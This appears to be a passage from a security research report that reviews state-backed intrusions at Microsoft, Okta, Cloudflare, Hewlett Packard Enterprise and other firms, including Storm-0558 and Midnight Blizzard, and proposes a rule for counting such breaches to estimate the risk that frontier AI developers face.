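Amazon's cloud business gives each customer separate keys for each user or role. The system derives narrower keys from these to sign requests, and each signature authorizes only one specific action. An intruder who intercepts a signed request can at most repeat that request. Oracle requires each customer to sign every request with the customer's own key pair. Going by these descriptions, a thief could not use one customer's key to open another customer's account.

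The table compares some of the practices the Board recommends with what it found at Microsoft. Each practice was already in use at one or more large cloud companies.

| Practice | How it hinders a thief | What the Board found at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent automatic rotation | A stolen key soon stops working | Manual rotation of consumer keys, halted in 2021 |
| A record of every token issued | A forged token is missing from the record | The service accepted tokens that Microsoft had not issued |
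| Separate keys for each customer | One key opens one customer's data | One key covered all consumers and, through the flaw, businesses |
| Tokens tied to one session or request | A captured token is useless elsewhere | Anyone who held a token could use it |
| One shared library for checking tokens | All services apply the same checks | Different libraries in different systems |
| Keys kept in isolated systems | The key is harder to copy | Insufficient protection of the consumer keys |

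The Board got its information on Amazon and Oracle from the companies' own briefings and does not report testing their systems. Neither company is known to have lost a key like Microsoft's, but a clean public record is weak evidence here too, and the design of their systems is stronger evidence.

The judgment is convincing as it applies to the reading of the mail. The key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had retired it on schedule. If the mail service had checked which system the key came from, this attack on the State and Commerce Departments would have failed. An alarm for tokens that Microsoft's own software had not produced would probably have exposed the group early.

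Nobody knows how the key was stolen, so nobody can say what would have prevented the theft. Frequent key rotation protects a company less if the intruder still has access and can steal the replacement. Without the key, a determined state might still have found another way into the mailboxes, though probably with more effort and a higher risk of discovery.

The usual argument that AI developers are vulnerable because even Microsoft was breached depends on Microsoft having been well defended. That argument is weaker if, as the Board found, Microsoft was behind its main competitors in the area the intruders exploited. The case is better evidence of what a state can do to a rich company that has neglected an old system. How far Microsoft distorts the average has to be settled when calculating the base rate.

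This should give AI developers only limited reassurance, because the Board blamed Microsoft's culture more than any single mistake. It found that the company had made security investment and risk management too low a priority. AI developers also compete to release products quickly, and could put off replacing an awkward old system for fear of an outage.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its response, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the Board had finished its review. Two months later, Microsoft disclosed that a Russian group, Midnight Blizzard, had broken into its corporate email. The Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to oversee the reforms closely and to publish a plan with deadlines. It also suggested that Microsoft consider putting security ahead of new features for a time, and cited a 2002 email in which Bill Gates had told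 employees to do so.

Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, a commentary on an early report, objected that Microsoft had not halted development of its main products as it had in 2002, but said the company seemed sincere. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the work on SFI at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for eleven months.

Microsoft made the change most relevant to Storm-0558 early, announcing in September 2024 that it had moved the signing keys for both consumer and business tokens into hardware security modules, with automatic rotation. TechTarget contrasted this with the Board's criticism that the consumer system had lacked such rotation. A hardware security module stores a key and signs with it internally, so other software can request a signature without holding the key. This should make it much harder for a key to end up in a crash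 dump, and rotation should make a key that does leak expire sooner.

The latest details on signing keys come from a status page that Microsoft based on its November 2025 report. By then Microsoft had moved about 95 percent of the machines that sign Entra ID tokens to a more protected form of computing. Its standard libraries checked more than 94 percent of Entra ID tokens within Microsoft, and other code handled the remaining few percent. Wider use of these libraries addresses the flaw of 2022, which arose because engineers relied on a library for a check that it left to them.

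Microsoft also now aims to keep security logs for at least two years. That minimum would not have guaranteed that logs from April and May 2021, the first months of the intrusion through Affirmed, still existed when the investigation began in June 2023. The Board had recommended keeping logs of access to a key while it is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), the fourth in the series, lists three objectives that have met their targets, three that are close, and twelve more with significant progress. The status page from the previous report listed 29 objectives. If the list has not shrunk, about eleven had not yet made significant progress more than two and a half years after the initiative began.

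Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login methods now protect 99.97 percent of user and device combinations at the company. This helps against ordinary password theft, but it would have done little against Storm-0558. In 2021 the group reused a token from an engineer who had already logged in, and in 2023 it forged tokens without logging in. A more relevant figure is that Microsoft has isolated 98.7 percent of the credentials that could otherwise let an intruder cross from one part of its systems to another.

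Microsoft reports all these figures itself and chooses what to measure. As an outside check, the Board had proposed that CISA ask the major cloud companies each year which of the recommended practices they had in place, and publish the answers along with the names of any companies that refused. Such a check would be better evidence of Microsoft's current risk than the company's own percentages.

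## Midnight Blizzard's access to Microsoft's email and source code

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. It is also called Nobelium, APT29 and Cozy Bear. According to ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*, the group got into Pentagon networks in 2015 and the Democratic National Committee's servers a year later. In late 2023 it broke into Microsoft's corporate email, then used what it found there to reach source code. It had already downloaded some Microsoft source code in 2020, during the SolarWinds campaign.

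### SolarWinds at Microsoft and FireEye

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. The intruders broke into the system that builds Orion, and updates released between March and June 2020 carried the back door that Nevo described. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security company FireEye, compared this stage to cracking open a window without yet entering the house.

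The intruders went inside far fewer than the 18,000 or so organizations that had the back door. Microsoft could see about 60 of these victims through its cloud services, Mandia had read that the government knew of about 100, and Nevo's figure is more than 200. Using all 18,000 as a measure of theft would give a number roughly a hundred times too high.

The White House's *Fact Sheet Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) formally named the SVR and stated that US intelligence agencies had high confidence in the attribution.

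FireEye discovered the campaign because it followed up a minor alert. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021) recounts that the alert, in late November 2020, showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Employees often do this when a popular new phone comes out, but this employee had not registered the phone. FireEye put about 100 people on the investigation and announced the intrusion on December 8.

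That day FireEye (2020) also announced that the intruders had stolen its red team tools, which its staff use to imitate attackers and test customers' defenses. None of the tools exploited a flaw that wasn't already public, and FireEye released hundreds of countermeasures against them. By late February 2021 it had seen no evidence that anyone had used the stolen copies.

FireEye still didn't know how the intruders had got in. After exhausting their other leads, its investigators took apart the SolarWinds software, worked through more than a million lines of low-level code, and found the back door. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and published ways to detect the back door the next day. By then, the intruders had spent "several months" in FireEye's network, according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*.

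Few victims could have done this work. FireEye investigates break-ins professionally and had responded to more than 1,000 in 2020 alone. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing, asked whether anyone would have known about the campaign by then if FireEye had not detected it and chosen to come forward. Much of what the public knows about state intrusions in 2020 therefore depends on FireEye's unusual skill and its decision to disclose.

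Microsoft was among the organizations that found the SolarWinds back door on their networks. On December 31, 2020, Microsoft (2020) reported that the intruders had used an internal account to view source code in several repositories, though the account couldn't change any code. In its final report, Microsoft (2021) disclosed that they had also downloaded some code, including small parts of the Exchange mail system and of Azure's security and identity software. It found no evidence that they had accessed customer data or production services.

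Microsoft argued that viewing the code did not raise the risk to its products, because it lets employees across the company read source code and plans its defenses assuming attackers know it. This is reasonable for software, since a well-designed program stays secure when outsiders can read its code. The argument doesn't apply to model weights, because a thief who copies them has the valuable part of the model.

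The intruders' search terms suggested they were looking for secrets such as passwords and keys. Microsoft forbids employees to put these in source code and scans for violations. After the intrusion, it checked current and older versions of the code and found no live credentials for its production systems. If that check was thorough, the ordinary precaution of keeping secrets out of source code stopped the intruders from getting much further.

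The same group returned within months. SC Media reports that in 2021 it broke into a Microsoft employee's computer, stole account information and targeted Microsoft customers in 36 countries.

### The forgotten test account

In late November 2023 the group began trying common passwords on a limited number of Microsoft accounts, making few enough attempts to avoid attention. One password worked, and Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains that the account belonged to an old test environment and had no second login factor.

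The intruders used a test account to find an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They then used the application's permissions to open employees' mailboxes.

Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, about seven weeks after it began, and announced it on January 19. According to Microsoft (2024), the intruders had opened "a very small percentage" of its corporate email accounts and copied some emails and attachments. The accounts included those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff.

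The group was initially looking for information about itself. US officials suspected a similar motive behind Aurora. An AI developer that investigates how state hackers use its models would also hold such information, and might attract intruders who had no interest in the weights.

Microsoft's investigators found the activity themselves in logs of mailbox access, whereas a customer had alerted the company to the Storm-0558 intrusion. Their extensive knowledge of how Midnight Blizzard works helped them, and they might have taken longer to spot a group they knew less well.

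The failure was in how Microsoft ran its own systems. The company wrote that the attack did not result from a vulnerability in its products or services. Its policy would have required a second factor on any such account set up in 2024, but the old environment predated the policy and Microsoft had not updated it to comply. Similarly, the consumer signing key from 2016 should have been retired under Microsoft's rules but was not. This fits the Cyber Safety Review Board's finding that Microsoft had given security too low a priority. Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to old systems immediately, even where that disrupted its business.

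At the Senate hearing in 2021, Warner saw some truth in the idea that if a leading state sends its best hackers after almost any ordinary company, "chances are they're going to get in". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the hearing that at least 1,000 skilled engineers had probably worked on the SolarWinds operation. That was Microsoft's own estimate, and a victim has some reason to stress its attacker's strength. The intelligence service behind that operation got its foothold at Microsoft less than three years later by guessing a password.

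A much weaker attacker could have managed that first step, although getting from the test account to executives' mailboxes took more skill. The intrusion, like the theft of the signing key, is therefore weak evidence of what a state can do to a careful company.

But a large company can't easily rule out such a lapse, however much it spends on security. To take invented numbers, suppose a company has 1,000 forgotten accounts, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of being open to a guessed password. The chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. If heavy spending makes each account ten times less likely to be open, the chance falls to about 10 percent. An intruder who needs only one weak account can therefore succeed against a company that has secured nearly all of them. Isolating old systems helps because a guessed password then doesn't give the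 intruder access to the rest of the network.

### From stolen email to source code

Microsoft cut off the group's access to the mailboxes on or about January 13. On March 8, Microsoft (2024) reported that in recent weeks the group had used information from the stolen email to gain, or try to gain, further access, and that it had reached some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft did not say whether the group had copied any code.

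The stolen email contained various kinds of secrets, including some that customers had shared with Microsoft. In 2020 the group had searched Microsoft's source code for secrets and apparently found none that worked. Banning secrets from code gives little protection if employees and customers email them.

The group also increased some parts of its attack, such as password guessing, by as much as tenfold in February compared with January, when the volume was already large. The increase does not show how often the guesses worked, but it does show that the group pressed harder after being discovered. Mandia had described different behavior to the Senate in 2021, when he said these hackers "evaporated like ghosts" until their next operation once a victim could detect and stop them.

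On the same day, Microsoft amended its report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires listed companies to disclose serious cyber incidents. Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024) reproduces both versions. In the amended one, filed eight weeks after the mailbox breach, Microsoft wrote that the group was still using the stolen information and that further unauthorized access might occur.

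The first disclosure had therefore understated the damage. In January Microsoft wrote that there was no evidence that the group had any access to "customer environments, production systems, source code, or AI systems". The statement may have been accurate at the time, since the group may have reached the code only afterwards. The phrase "in recent weeks" in the March update suggests this but doesn't prove it. But Microsoft had been investigating for only a week, and a lack of evidence after one week is a poor guide to what an intruder has done or will do next.

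Microsoft had also disclosed the SolarWinds intrusion in stages. It first reported finding malicious software on its network, then said the intruders had viewed source code, and finally said they had downloaded some. After the second announcement, Engadget wrote that the hackers had got deeper into Microsoft's systems than the company had previously disclosed.

Anyone who classified the 2023 intrusion from the January announcement would have recorded a theft of internal data, but by March the intruders had reached source code. Other cases known only from an early announcement may also be in the wrong category. Such errors will usually make the share of footholds that end in the loss of a core asset look too low, because a company that announces a theft of email has no duty to the public to keep searching that email for secrets.

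Microsoft's January assurance about AI systems deserves the same caution as its assurance about source code. Microsoft did not repeat the AI assurance in its March update, but that omission is not evidence that the group reached any AI system. Microsoft did report that it had found no evidence that the customer-facing systems it hosted had been compromised. If that is right, the group never gained the kind of broad access to customers' mail that Storm-0558 had with its signing key.

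### The risk to customers

Customers were still at risk because the group had secrets that gave access to customers' accounts. On April 2, 2024, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to respond, and it published the order, *ED 24-02*, nine days later. In it, CISA disclosed that the group had copied correspondence between government agencies and Microsoft, and called this "a grave and unacceptable risk".

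Agencies that learned of exposed passwords or other login secrets had to replace them immediately. They had until April 30 to check their logs for misuse of the affected accounts. Every agency whose email the group had taken also had to determine what the messages contained and what harm their exposure could cause. The order covered only civilian agencies, but CISA (2024) warned that other organizations might be affected.

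CISA wrote in its order that the group was using the stolen login details to gain, or attempt to gain, access to the systems of Microsoft's customers. This is compatible with Microsoft's statement, since someone can log in to a customer's account with that customer's password without compromising the service itself. The order doesn't show that the group got into any agency's systems this way.

AI developers face a danger similar to the one in the RSA case. If an employee emails a password to a supplier, the developer's security then depends on how well the supplier protects its mailboxes and any forgotten test account that gives access to them.

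### The intrusion at Hewlett Packard Enterprise

Five days after Microsoft's announcement, the technology manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise disclosed that the same group appeared to have broken into its email too. According to the company's filing, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-24 Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co Cybersecurity Incident* (2024), someone notified the company on December 12, 2023, and the company concluded that the theft had begun in May. The intruders had taken data from a small percentage of mailboxes, including those of cybersecurity and sales staff. The company did not answer when a reporter asked who had notified it, according to The Record's *HPE tells SEC breached by Cozy Bear*.

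The company had missed an earlier chance to find the email theft. In June 2023 it learned that the group had copied a limited number of files from SharePoint, a document-sharing service. It brought in outside experts to investigate and tried to remove the intruders. It later judged that the two thefts were probably related. If so, the company and its experts overlooked an email theft that had already begun. The company learned of that theft only from the second warning, six months later.

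*Microsoft Says State-Sponsored Attackers Accessed Senior Leaders' Emails* (Crouse, 2024) notes that the two companies' cases may be connected only by the group behind them. But Hewlett Packard Enterprise's account of the damage also grew over time. In *Notice of Data Event* (Thomson, 2025), a lawyer for the company told Maryland's attorney general that it had begun warning individuals on January 29, 2025, more than thirteen months after the December notification, that the intruders might have seen their personal information. The company has reported losing files, email and possibly personal data, but has not reported that the group reached source code or signing keys. On that evidence, the intrusion counts as a theft of internal data.

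## The Okta support-system breach and the intrusion at Cloudflare

Some of the secrets in Microsoft's stolen email had come from its customers. In the autumn of 2023, an intruder found similar secrets in the support system of Okta, a US company that handles logins for other organizations. A few weeks later, someone used login details stolen in that breach to get into the systems of Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network that carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. Cloudflare believes a nation state was responsible for the intrusion into its systems, but the public still doesn't know who broke into Okta.

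### What Okta does

Employees of a company that uses Okta log in once, and Okta then confirms their identity to each program they use, such as those for mail, payroll, customer records and source code. The company's own Okta administrators decide who can open each program, and they can create accounts and reset passwords. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account may therefore get into many of the company's systems without attacking any of them directly.

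Okta had more than 18,000 customers at the time, about 5,900 staff and more than $2 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could afford good security. Its chief executive, Todd McKinnon, called it "one of the most targeted companies in the world" on an earnings call (Refinitiv, *Q3 2024 Okta Inc Earnings Call*, 2023). The intruder got in through a part of the company that had received less attention than the product and its infrastructure, where McKinnon said Okta's security work had often gone. He also said on the call that Okta was "short of where we need to be".

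### How the intruder got in

When a customer reports a problem, Okta's support staff often ask for a recording of the browser session, known as a HAR file. The recording can include access tokens, which often let anyone who copies them act as the logged-in user. Okta advised customers to remove tokens before sending these files, but some customers didn't.

Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, explained in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* how the intruder probably reached the files. The support system contained a service account (an account for software rather than a person) that could view and update customers' cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password had ended up in the employee's Google account. Okta thinks the intruder most likely got them by compromising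 the Google account or one of the employee's personal devices.

The intruder had access from September 28 to October 17, 2023, and reached files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1 percent of Okta's customers. Some of the files contained tokens, which the intruder used to hijack five customers' sessions.

Bradbury (2023) stressed in Okta's first public notice, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*, that the support system was separate from the login service, which was unaffected. But this separation gave customers little protection, because tokens stored in the support system worked on the login service. Bradbury later conceded in The Record's *Okta’s security chief on the company’s own cyberattack and how the ‘battleground’* that Okta had been wrong to concentrate its protection on the login service and needed to defend everything else to the same standard.

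On November 29, Okta disclosed that on the first day of the breach, the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system. The list covered nearly all of Okta's customers. The exceptions had separate support systems and included customers in two high-security environments for government work. The list contained no passwords, but many of the people on it were Okta administrators, which made it useful for phishing.

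Investigators had missed this at first because they had recreated the intruder's report with a filter on. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* explains that staff later noticed that the intruder's file was larger than theirs, and that removing the filter brought the sizes much closer. In less than four weeks, Okta's account of the damage had grown from 134 customers to almost all of them. Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had also underestimated their breaches at first. According to Okta, an outside forensics company, Stroz Friedberg, later found no malicious activity beyond what Okta had by then reported.

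### The customers who noticed first

Three security companies saw signs of the breach before Okta confirmed it to them.

| Customer | First noticed the attack | Breach at Okta confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password | September 29 | October 20 |
| BeyondTrust | October 2 | October 19 |
| Cloudflare | October 18 | October 19 |

*Five Lessons Learned From Okta's Support Site Breach* (Sanabria, 2024) describes how an employee at the password manager company 1Password received an email about a report on Okta administrators that the employee had supposedly requested. 1Password stopped the intruder's activity and told Okta the same day. Okta began investigating but suspected that 1Password had itself fallen victim to malware or phishing. The intruder reached no user data, according to *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* (Canahuati, 2023).

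BeyondTrust had stronger evidence. On October 2, one of its administrators uploaded a HAR file at Okta's request, and within thirty minutes someone tried to use the token in it. BeyondTrust's own rules blocked access to the administrator's control panel, so the intruder switched to an API the rules didn't cover and created an account with a name like those of existing service accounts. BeyondTrust disabled the account before anyone could use it.

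By the next day BeyondTrust had ruled out a compromise of its own systems and asked Okta's support staff to involve their security team. BeyondTrust (2023) lists two further calls, on October 11 and 13, in which the company explained to Okta's security staff why it thought Okta had been breached. Okta confirmed the breach on October 19, seventeen days after the first warning.

Okta examined its logs during this time but missed the suspicious downloads for fourteen days. Opening a file from within a support case created a different kind of log entry from opening it in a general list of files. The intruder used the general list, and the investigators looked only at entries linked to cases. On October 13, BeyondTrust gave Okta an IP address that the intruder had used. Searching for that address led Okta to the service account, which it disabled on October 17.

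The hijacking had still not ended on October 18, when Cloudflare found an intruder using a stolen token in its Okta account. This was more than 24 hours before Okta notified Cloudflare. Cloudflare traced the attack to Okta and contacted the company first. Okta's logs had been missing the last hours of the intruder's access. When the complete logs arrived, Okta found more stolen files. On October 19, it cancelled the tokens in them and identified Cloudflare as a target. The token used against Cloudflare was probably in one of those files.

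Okta's timeline also lists an unnamed customer that reported suspicious activity on October 12. So four of the five customers with hijacked sessions seem to have noticed something before Okta told them. As at FireEye and the State Department, discovery depended on victims with unusually good security teams. A typical customer might have missed the odd login, or believed Okta's suggestion that the problem was probably on the customer's side.

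### The four credentials Cloudflare didn't change

*How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023), published on October 20, reported that the intruder had compromised two employees' Okta accounts, but that Cloudflare had contained the incident before the intruder could gain lasting access. Cloudflare also urged Okta to take any report of compromise seriously and act immediately.

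But the breach had also exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials, and Cloudflare had failed to replace four of them: one access token and the login details of three service accounts. Staff wrongly believed that nobody used these four. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, a detailed account by Cloudflare executives Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes what happened next.

On November 14, an intruder began testing where the credentials worked. The credentials failed on Cloudflare's Okta login and customer dashboard, but one gave access to a cloud environment that held no customer data and had no connection to Cloudflare's main network. The next day, the intruder used two others to get into the company's internal wiki and bug database.

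The intruder opened only 202 of about 194,000 wiki pages and 36 of more than two million bug tickets. It searched for information about remote access, passwords and other secrets, and some of the tickets it opened were about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. On November 16 the intruder created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to get back in if Cloudflare closed the first account.

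On November 22, the intruder installed remote-control software on the server that ran these tools and got into the source code system. Over the next day they viewed 120 of 11,904 code repositories and prepared copies of 76. Cloudflare could not confirm whether the copies had left the company, so it treated them as stolen. Nearly all of the code dealt with how the network was run, including its backups, identity systems and remote access.

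An automated alert exposed the intruder on November 23, nine days after the first probing. It reached the security team two minutes after the intruder added a service account to a group of administrators. Staff disabled the account 35 minutes after the alert, and the last known activity was the next morning. Cloudflare mentions no alert when the intruder created the false employee account a week earlier, so an intruder content with fewer privileges might have stayed longer.

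### What segmentation protected

Cloudflare had segmented its systems, so a login for one part didn't automatically give access to another. The intruder tried to reach several systems, including those for building and releasing software, and failed each time. Cloudflare attributes this to its access controls, firewall rules and the physical security keys its employees use to log in.

The protection had at least one gap because Cloudflare had not enforced an access rule for a server in a new data center in São Paulo. This let the intruder try to connect, but the server refused the login. The data center was not yet in use.

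Cloudflare says it found no evidence that the intruder reached its global network, customer databases, encryption keys or AI models. This is the victim's own account, but the security company CrowdStrike, which Cloudflare brought in, investigated separately and found no activity Cloudflare had missed. The case is good evidence that an intruder with valid credentials and more than a week inside a company can still fail to reach what the company guards most closely.

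The intrusion is weaker evidence that Cloudflare protected its source code, since the intruder reached the code with one of the four leaked credentials. Cloudflare has published much of its code and considers it less valuable than the code of companies that distribute software to users. It worried more about secrets and flaws in the code that could help in a later attack. Although Cloudflare didn't consider the code a core asset, by the standard applied to Google and Microsoft this was access to source code with a presumed theft.

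### What the response cost

Much of Cloudflare's technical staff worked on a project called "Code Red" from November 27 to January 5. They replaced every credential for the company's production systems, more than 5,000, and checked 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder. They also reinstalled the software on every machine in the global network and restarted each one. Cloudflare sent the equipment from its São Paulo data center back to the manufacturers. They found nothing wrong with it, but Cloudflare replaced it anyway.

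Cloudflare did not say how much the project cost, but it was the company's highest priority for more than a month. Much of the work was precautionary. Cloudflare's investigators believed the intruder's access had been limited, but they could not assume that their logs were complete, and the intruder had been reading about how the network worked. A company that only wanted to remove the known intruder could have stopped on November 24. The amount of work is therefore a poor measure of the damage, but it shows how much a careful company may have to do to trust its systems again after a small theft.

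McKinnon told investors that Okta would delay new products by about ninety days to concentrate on security. Okta also added a setting, at first optional for customers, that requires administrators to log in again if their session moves to a different network. This makes a copied token much less useful to someone on another network. Bradbury told The Record that the change would have affected almost all of the past attacks on customers that Okta had analyzed.

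### A supplier as the way in

The intruder probably moved from an Okta employee's personal Google account to Okta's support system, and from there to Cloudflare's wiki and source code. At each stage after the first, the intruder used valid credentials. Neither company reported that the intruder had exploited a flaw in its software. Like the RSA theft, the case shows how a company's security can depend on a supplier's, although Cloudflare could have prevented the intrusion into its own systems by replacing all of the exposed credentials.

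Okta's support arrangements had exposed its customers before. In early 2022, the criminal group Lapsus$ got access through a computer used by a support engineer at Sitel, an outside contractor, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2023). Cloudflare investigated that breach too, found that the hackers had not reached its systems, and credited its employees' hardware keys. Those keys helped less in October 2023, because the stolen token came from a session an employee had already logged in to.

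Hackers have continued to reach companies through their suppliers. In August 2025, they broke into Drift, a marketing service owned by Salesloft, and used its stolen credentials to take data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Bradbury said in Computer Weekly's *The Security Interviews* that the attack hit hundreds of companies but not Okta, because Okta had turned on security features that the others had not.

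A frontier AI developer that uses such suppliers needs to know which of its secrets each one holds, and be able to replace all of those secrets quickly when the supplier reports a breach.

### Who was behind the two intrusions

Okta has not publicly named a state or anyone else as responsible. On the day of the first public notice, its deputy chief information security officer, Charlotte Wylie, told KrebsOnSecurity that the attacker was "a known threat actor" that Okta believed had targeted it and its customers before, but she declined to identify the attacker.

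Wylie's description could fit a criminal group or, equally, a state group that had attacked Okta before. According to The Hacker News' *Okta Data Breach* (2023), the criminal group Scattered Spider had targeted Okta as recently as August 2023 to try to gain administrators' permissions. Okta told TechTarget that other security companies had linked Scattered Spider to that summer's attacks on Okta's customers. In November 2024, US prosecutors charged five alleged members over intrusions at technology companies between 2021 and 2023, and KrebsOnSecurity lists Okta among the victims. Hackers targeted Okta more than once in those years, so the charges don't establish who carried out the October breach.

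On February 1, 2024, Cloudflare wrote that it believed a "nation state attacker" had carried out the attack, seeking lasting and widespread access to its global network. It said it based this judgment on work with colleagues in industry and government, but it did not publish the evidence or name a country. The intruder's searches somewhat support the judgment because they concerned the network's design and management and did not target customer data, but a criminal group planning a larger attack might have read the same pages.

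Prince and colleagues write as though a single intruder was responsible for both breaches, but they don't explain how they know. Whoever broke into Okta could have sold or passed on Cloudflare's credentials, and nearly four weeks passed between the attack that Cloudflare stopped in October and the first probing in November. The same intruder could also have spent that time waiting for the first investigation to end. The intruders at BeyondTrust and Cloudflare both created accounts disguised as legitimate ones, but this technique is too common to identify anyone.

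The attribution to a state is less certain for the Okta breach than for the Cloudflare intrusion. To illustrate with invented numbers, if there is an 80 percent chance that a state attacked Cloudflare and, given that, a 75 percent chance that the same group had broken into Okta, the chance that both are true is 60 percent. The total chance that a state breached Okta would be somewhat higher, because a state might also have done so in the remaining 40 percent of cases. The estimate would be lower if a sale of the credentials were considered more likely.

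Later statements have added little evidence about who breached Okta. In May 2024, Bradbury told The Record that "other companies have attributed our incident in October back to nation-state activity." He didn't name those companies or say whether Okta agreed, but he apparently found the idea plausible, since he gave the breach as an example of growing interest from states. If he meant Cloudflare, his remark isn't independent evidence. The Record nevertheless stated as fact in the article's introduction that nation-state attackers were responsible. In its annual report that year, Okta (2024) listed both states and organized crime among the threats it faced, but didn't connect either to the breach.

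Techzine's *Hackers deploy login credentials they stole at Okta to hack Cloudflare* goes further and claims, without giving a source, that the hackers "in all likelihood" have ties to the Chinese government. Cloudflare's account contains nothing to support this, and Reuters' *Cloudflare says state-backed hackers tried to burrow into its global network* (2024) noted that Cloudflare had not identified the hackers. No government appears to have publicly attributed either intrusion since.

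The two incidents therefore need different labels. The Cloudflare incident is a probable state intrusion in Cloudflare's own judgment, with no country named and source code presumed stolen. The Okta incident is a confirmed breach by an unknown intruder, possibly a state, who stole internal data and tokens that opened customers' accounts. Any count that includes both should treat them as linked, because the Cloudflare intrusion depended on the Okta breach.

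## Which companies and intrusions belong in the count

People know about the intrusions at Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare because they happened and became public, so they don't give a rate on their own, just as the thefts in the bicycle example don't. Adding more famous breaches doesn't produce a rate either.

The solution is to choose the companies and years first, for reasons unrelated to breaches, and only then look for intrusions.

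### A rule for the count

A workable rule has five parts:

1. The companies are Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta (formerly Facebook) and Microsoft, which business writers often group together as Big Tech.
2. The period is the twenty years from 2006 to 2025. A company joins in the first year its revenue passes $1 billion. This affects only Meta, which joins in 2010.
3. An intrusion counts if someone working for a government gained unauthorized access to the company's own computers, accounts or online services. Tricking a user out of a password doesn't count. Tapped cables and recruited employees go on separate lists.
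4. The company, a government or a court must have confirmed the intrusion, and someone with access to the evidence must have publicly attributed it to a state.
5. Break-ins by one group that seem to belong to the same operation count once, in the year of entry.

The start date matters because Google has only one case, Aurora. A period starting in 2009 would open with Aurora, which would look like choosing the date to fit the case, and one starting in 2010 would leave it out. Using twenty full years avoids both problems, but companies rarely admitted to such intrusions before Google's announcement in January 2010, so the count probably misses some in the first years.

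The period ends with 2025 because 2026 isn't over and state intrusions often take a long time to surface. No new state break-in at any of the five companies appears to have become public in the first nine months of 2026.

The fourth condition excludes most of the companies that unnamed sources listed as victims of Aurora. The attributions that remain vary widely in quality, so the tables below grade them. An attribution is *strong* if a government or official review named the state, or if prosecutors charged the state's officers. It is *moderate* if only the victim or outside analysts tied the intruder to a particular state, and *weak* if the victim blamed a state without naming one.

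These are the intrusions at the five companies that meet the rule:

| Company and year of entry | State | Attribution | What the intruders reached | Who noticed first | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 (Aurora) | China | Moderate | Intellectual property, reportedly including login source code | Google | Unknown |
| Microsoft, 2020 (SolarWinds) | Russia | Strong | Source code | FireEye, on its own network | Not published |
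| Microsoft, 2021 (an employee's computer) | Russia | Moderate | Customers' account information | Microsoft | Not published |
| Microsoft, 2021 (Storm-0558) | China | Strong | Internal documents, probably a signing key, then customers' email | US State Department | About a month for the email, perhaps two years for the key |
| Microsoft, 2023 (Midnight Blizzard) | Russia | Strong | Email, then source code | Microsoft | About seven weeks |

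Storm-0558 has one entry because Microsoft believes that the group, during its 2021 intrusion, stole the key it used to read customers' mail in 2023. If the two events were unrelated, each would have its own entry.

### Amazon, Apple and Meta

Amazon, Apple and Meta have no entries, although they account for more than half of the company-years. None of them appears to have had a publicly known state intrusion into its core systems during the period.

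The excluded case that came closest to qualifying dates from early 2013, when three of the five companies, Facebook (now Meta), Apple and Microsoft, each disclosed that malware from a website for app developers had infected some employees' computers. None of them blamed a government, and the security company Symantec later concluded that the hackers were probably spying on companies for profit. If investigators had tied the hackers to a state, the table would have eight entries, including the first for Apple and the first for Meta.

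Attacks by people with far fewer resources than a state can help test how reliably a clean record indicates strong security. Ladish and Heim's *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* includes among its examples the 2022 hack of the chipmaker Nvidia by Lapsus$ and the 2020 hijacking of prominent Twitter accounts. Teenagers apparently carried out both. In the Twitter case, the hackers manipulated a few employees to get their login details, then used internal tools to take over accounts including Elon Musk's and Bill Gates's.

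A state could have done anything these teenagers did, because an intelligence agency can also deceive employees and has more people and money. But this doesn't show how often states break into such companies, because a state may not want what the company has or may not accept the risk of getting caught. Lapsus$ boasted about its break-ins, while a spy agency usually wants to stay hidden for months, which is harder than getting in.

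Ladish and Heim also thought that good security practices could have stopped both attacks or made them much more expensive. A successful attack by teenagers is therefore evidence about a company's defenses at the time.

The Lapsus$ intrusions don't belong in a count of state intrusions, but they make it less reassuring that a company has no known state intrusion. If teenagers can break into such a company, it is more likely that no state seriously tried, or that one succeeded without the public finding out, than that strong defenses kept states out.

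### Yahoo, Juniper and F5

Yahoo would have been on almost any list of leading internet companies in 2006. It isn't among the five because it later declined and Verizon bought it in 2017. Choosing companies that are still large today can make the record look too good, since it leaves out companies that declined, including any whose breaches contributed. A second version of the count should therefore include Yahoo from 2006 until the sale.

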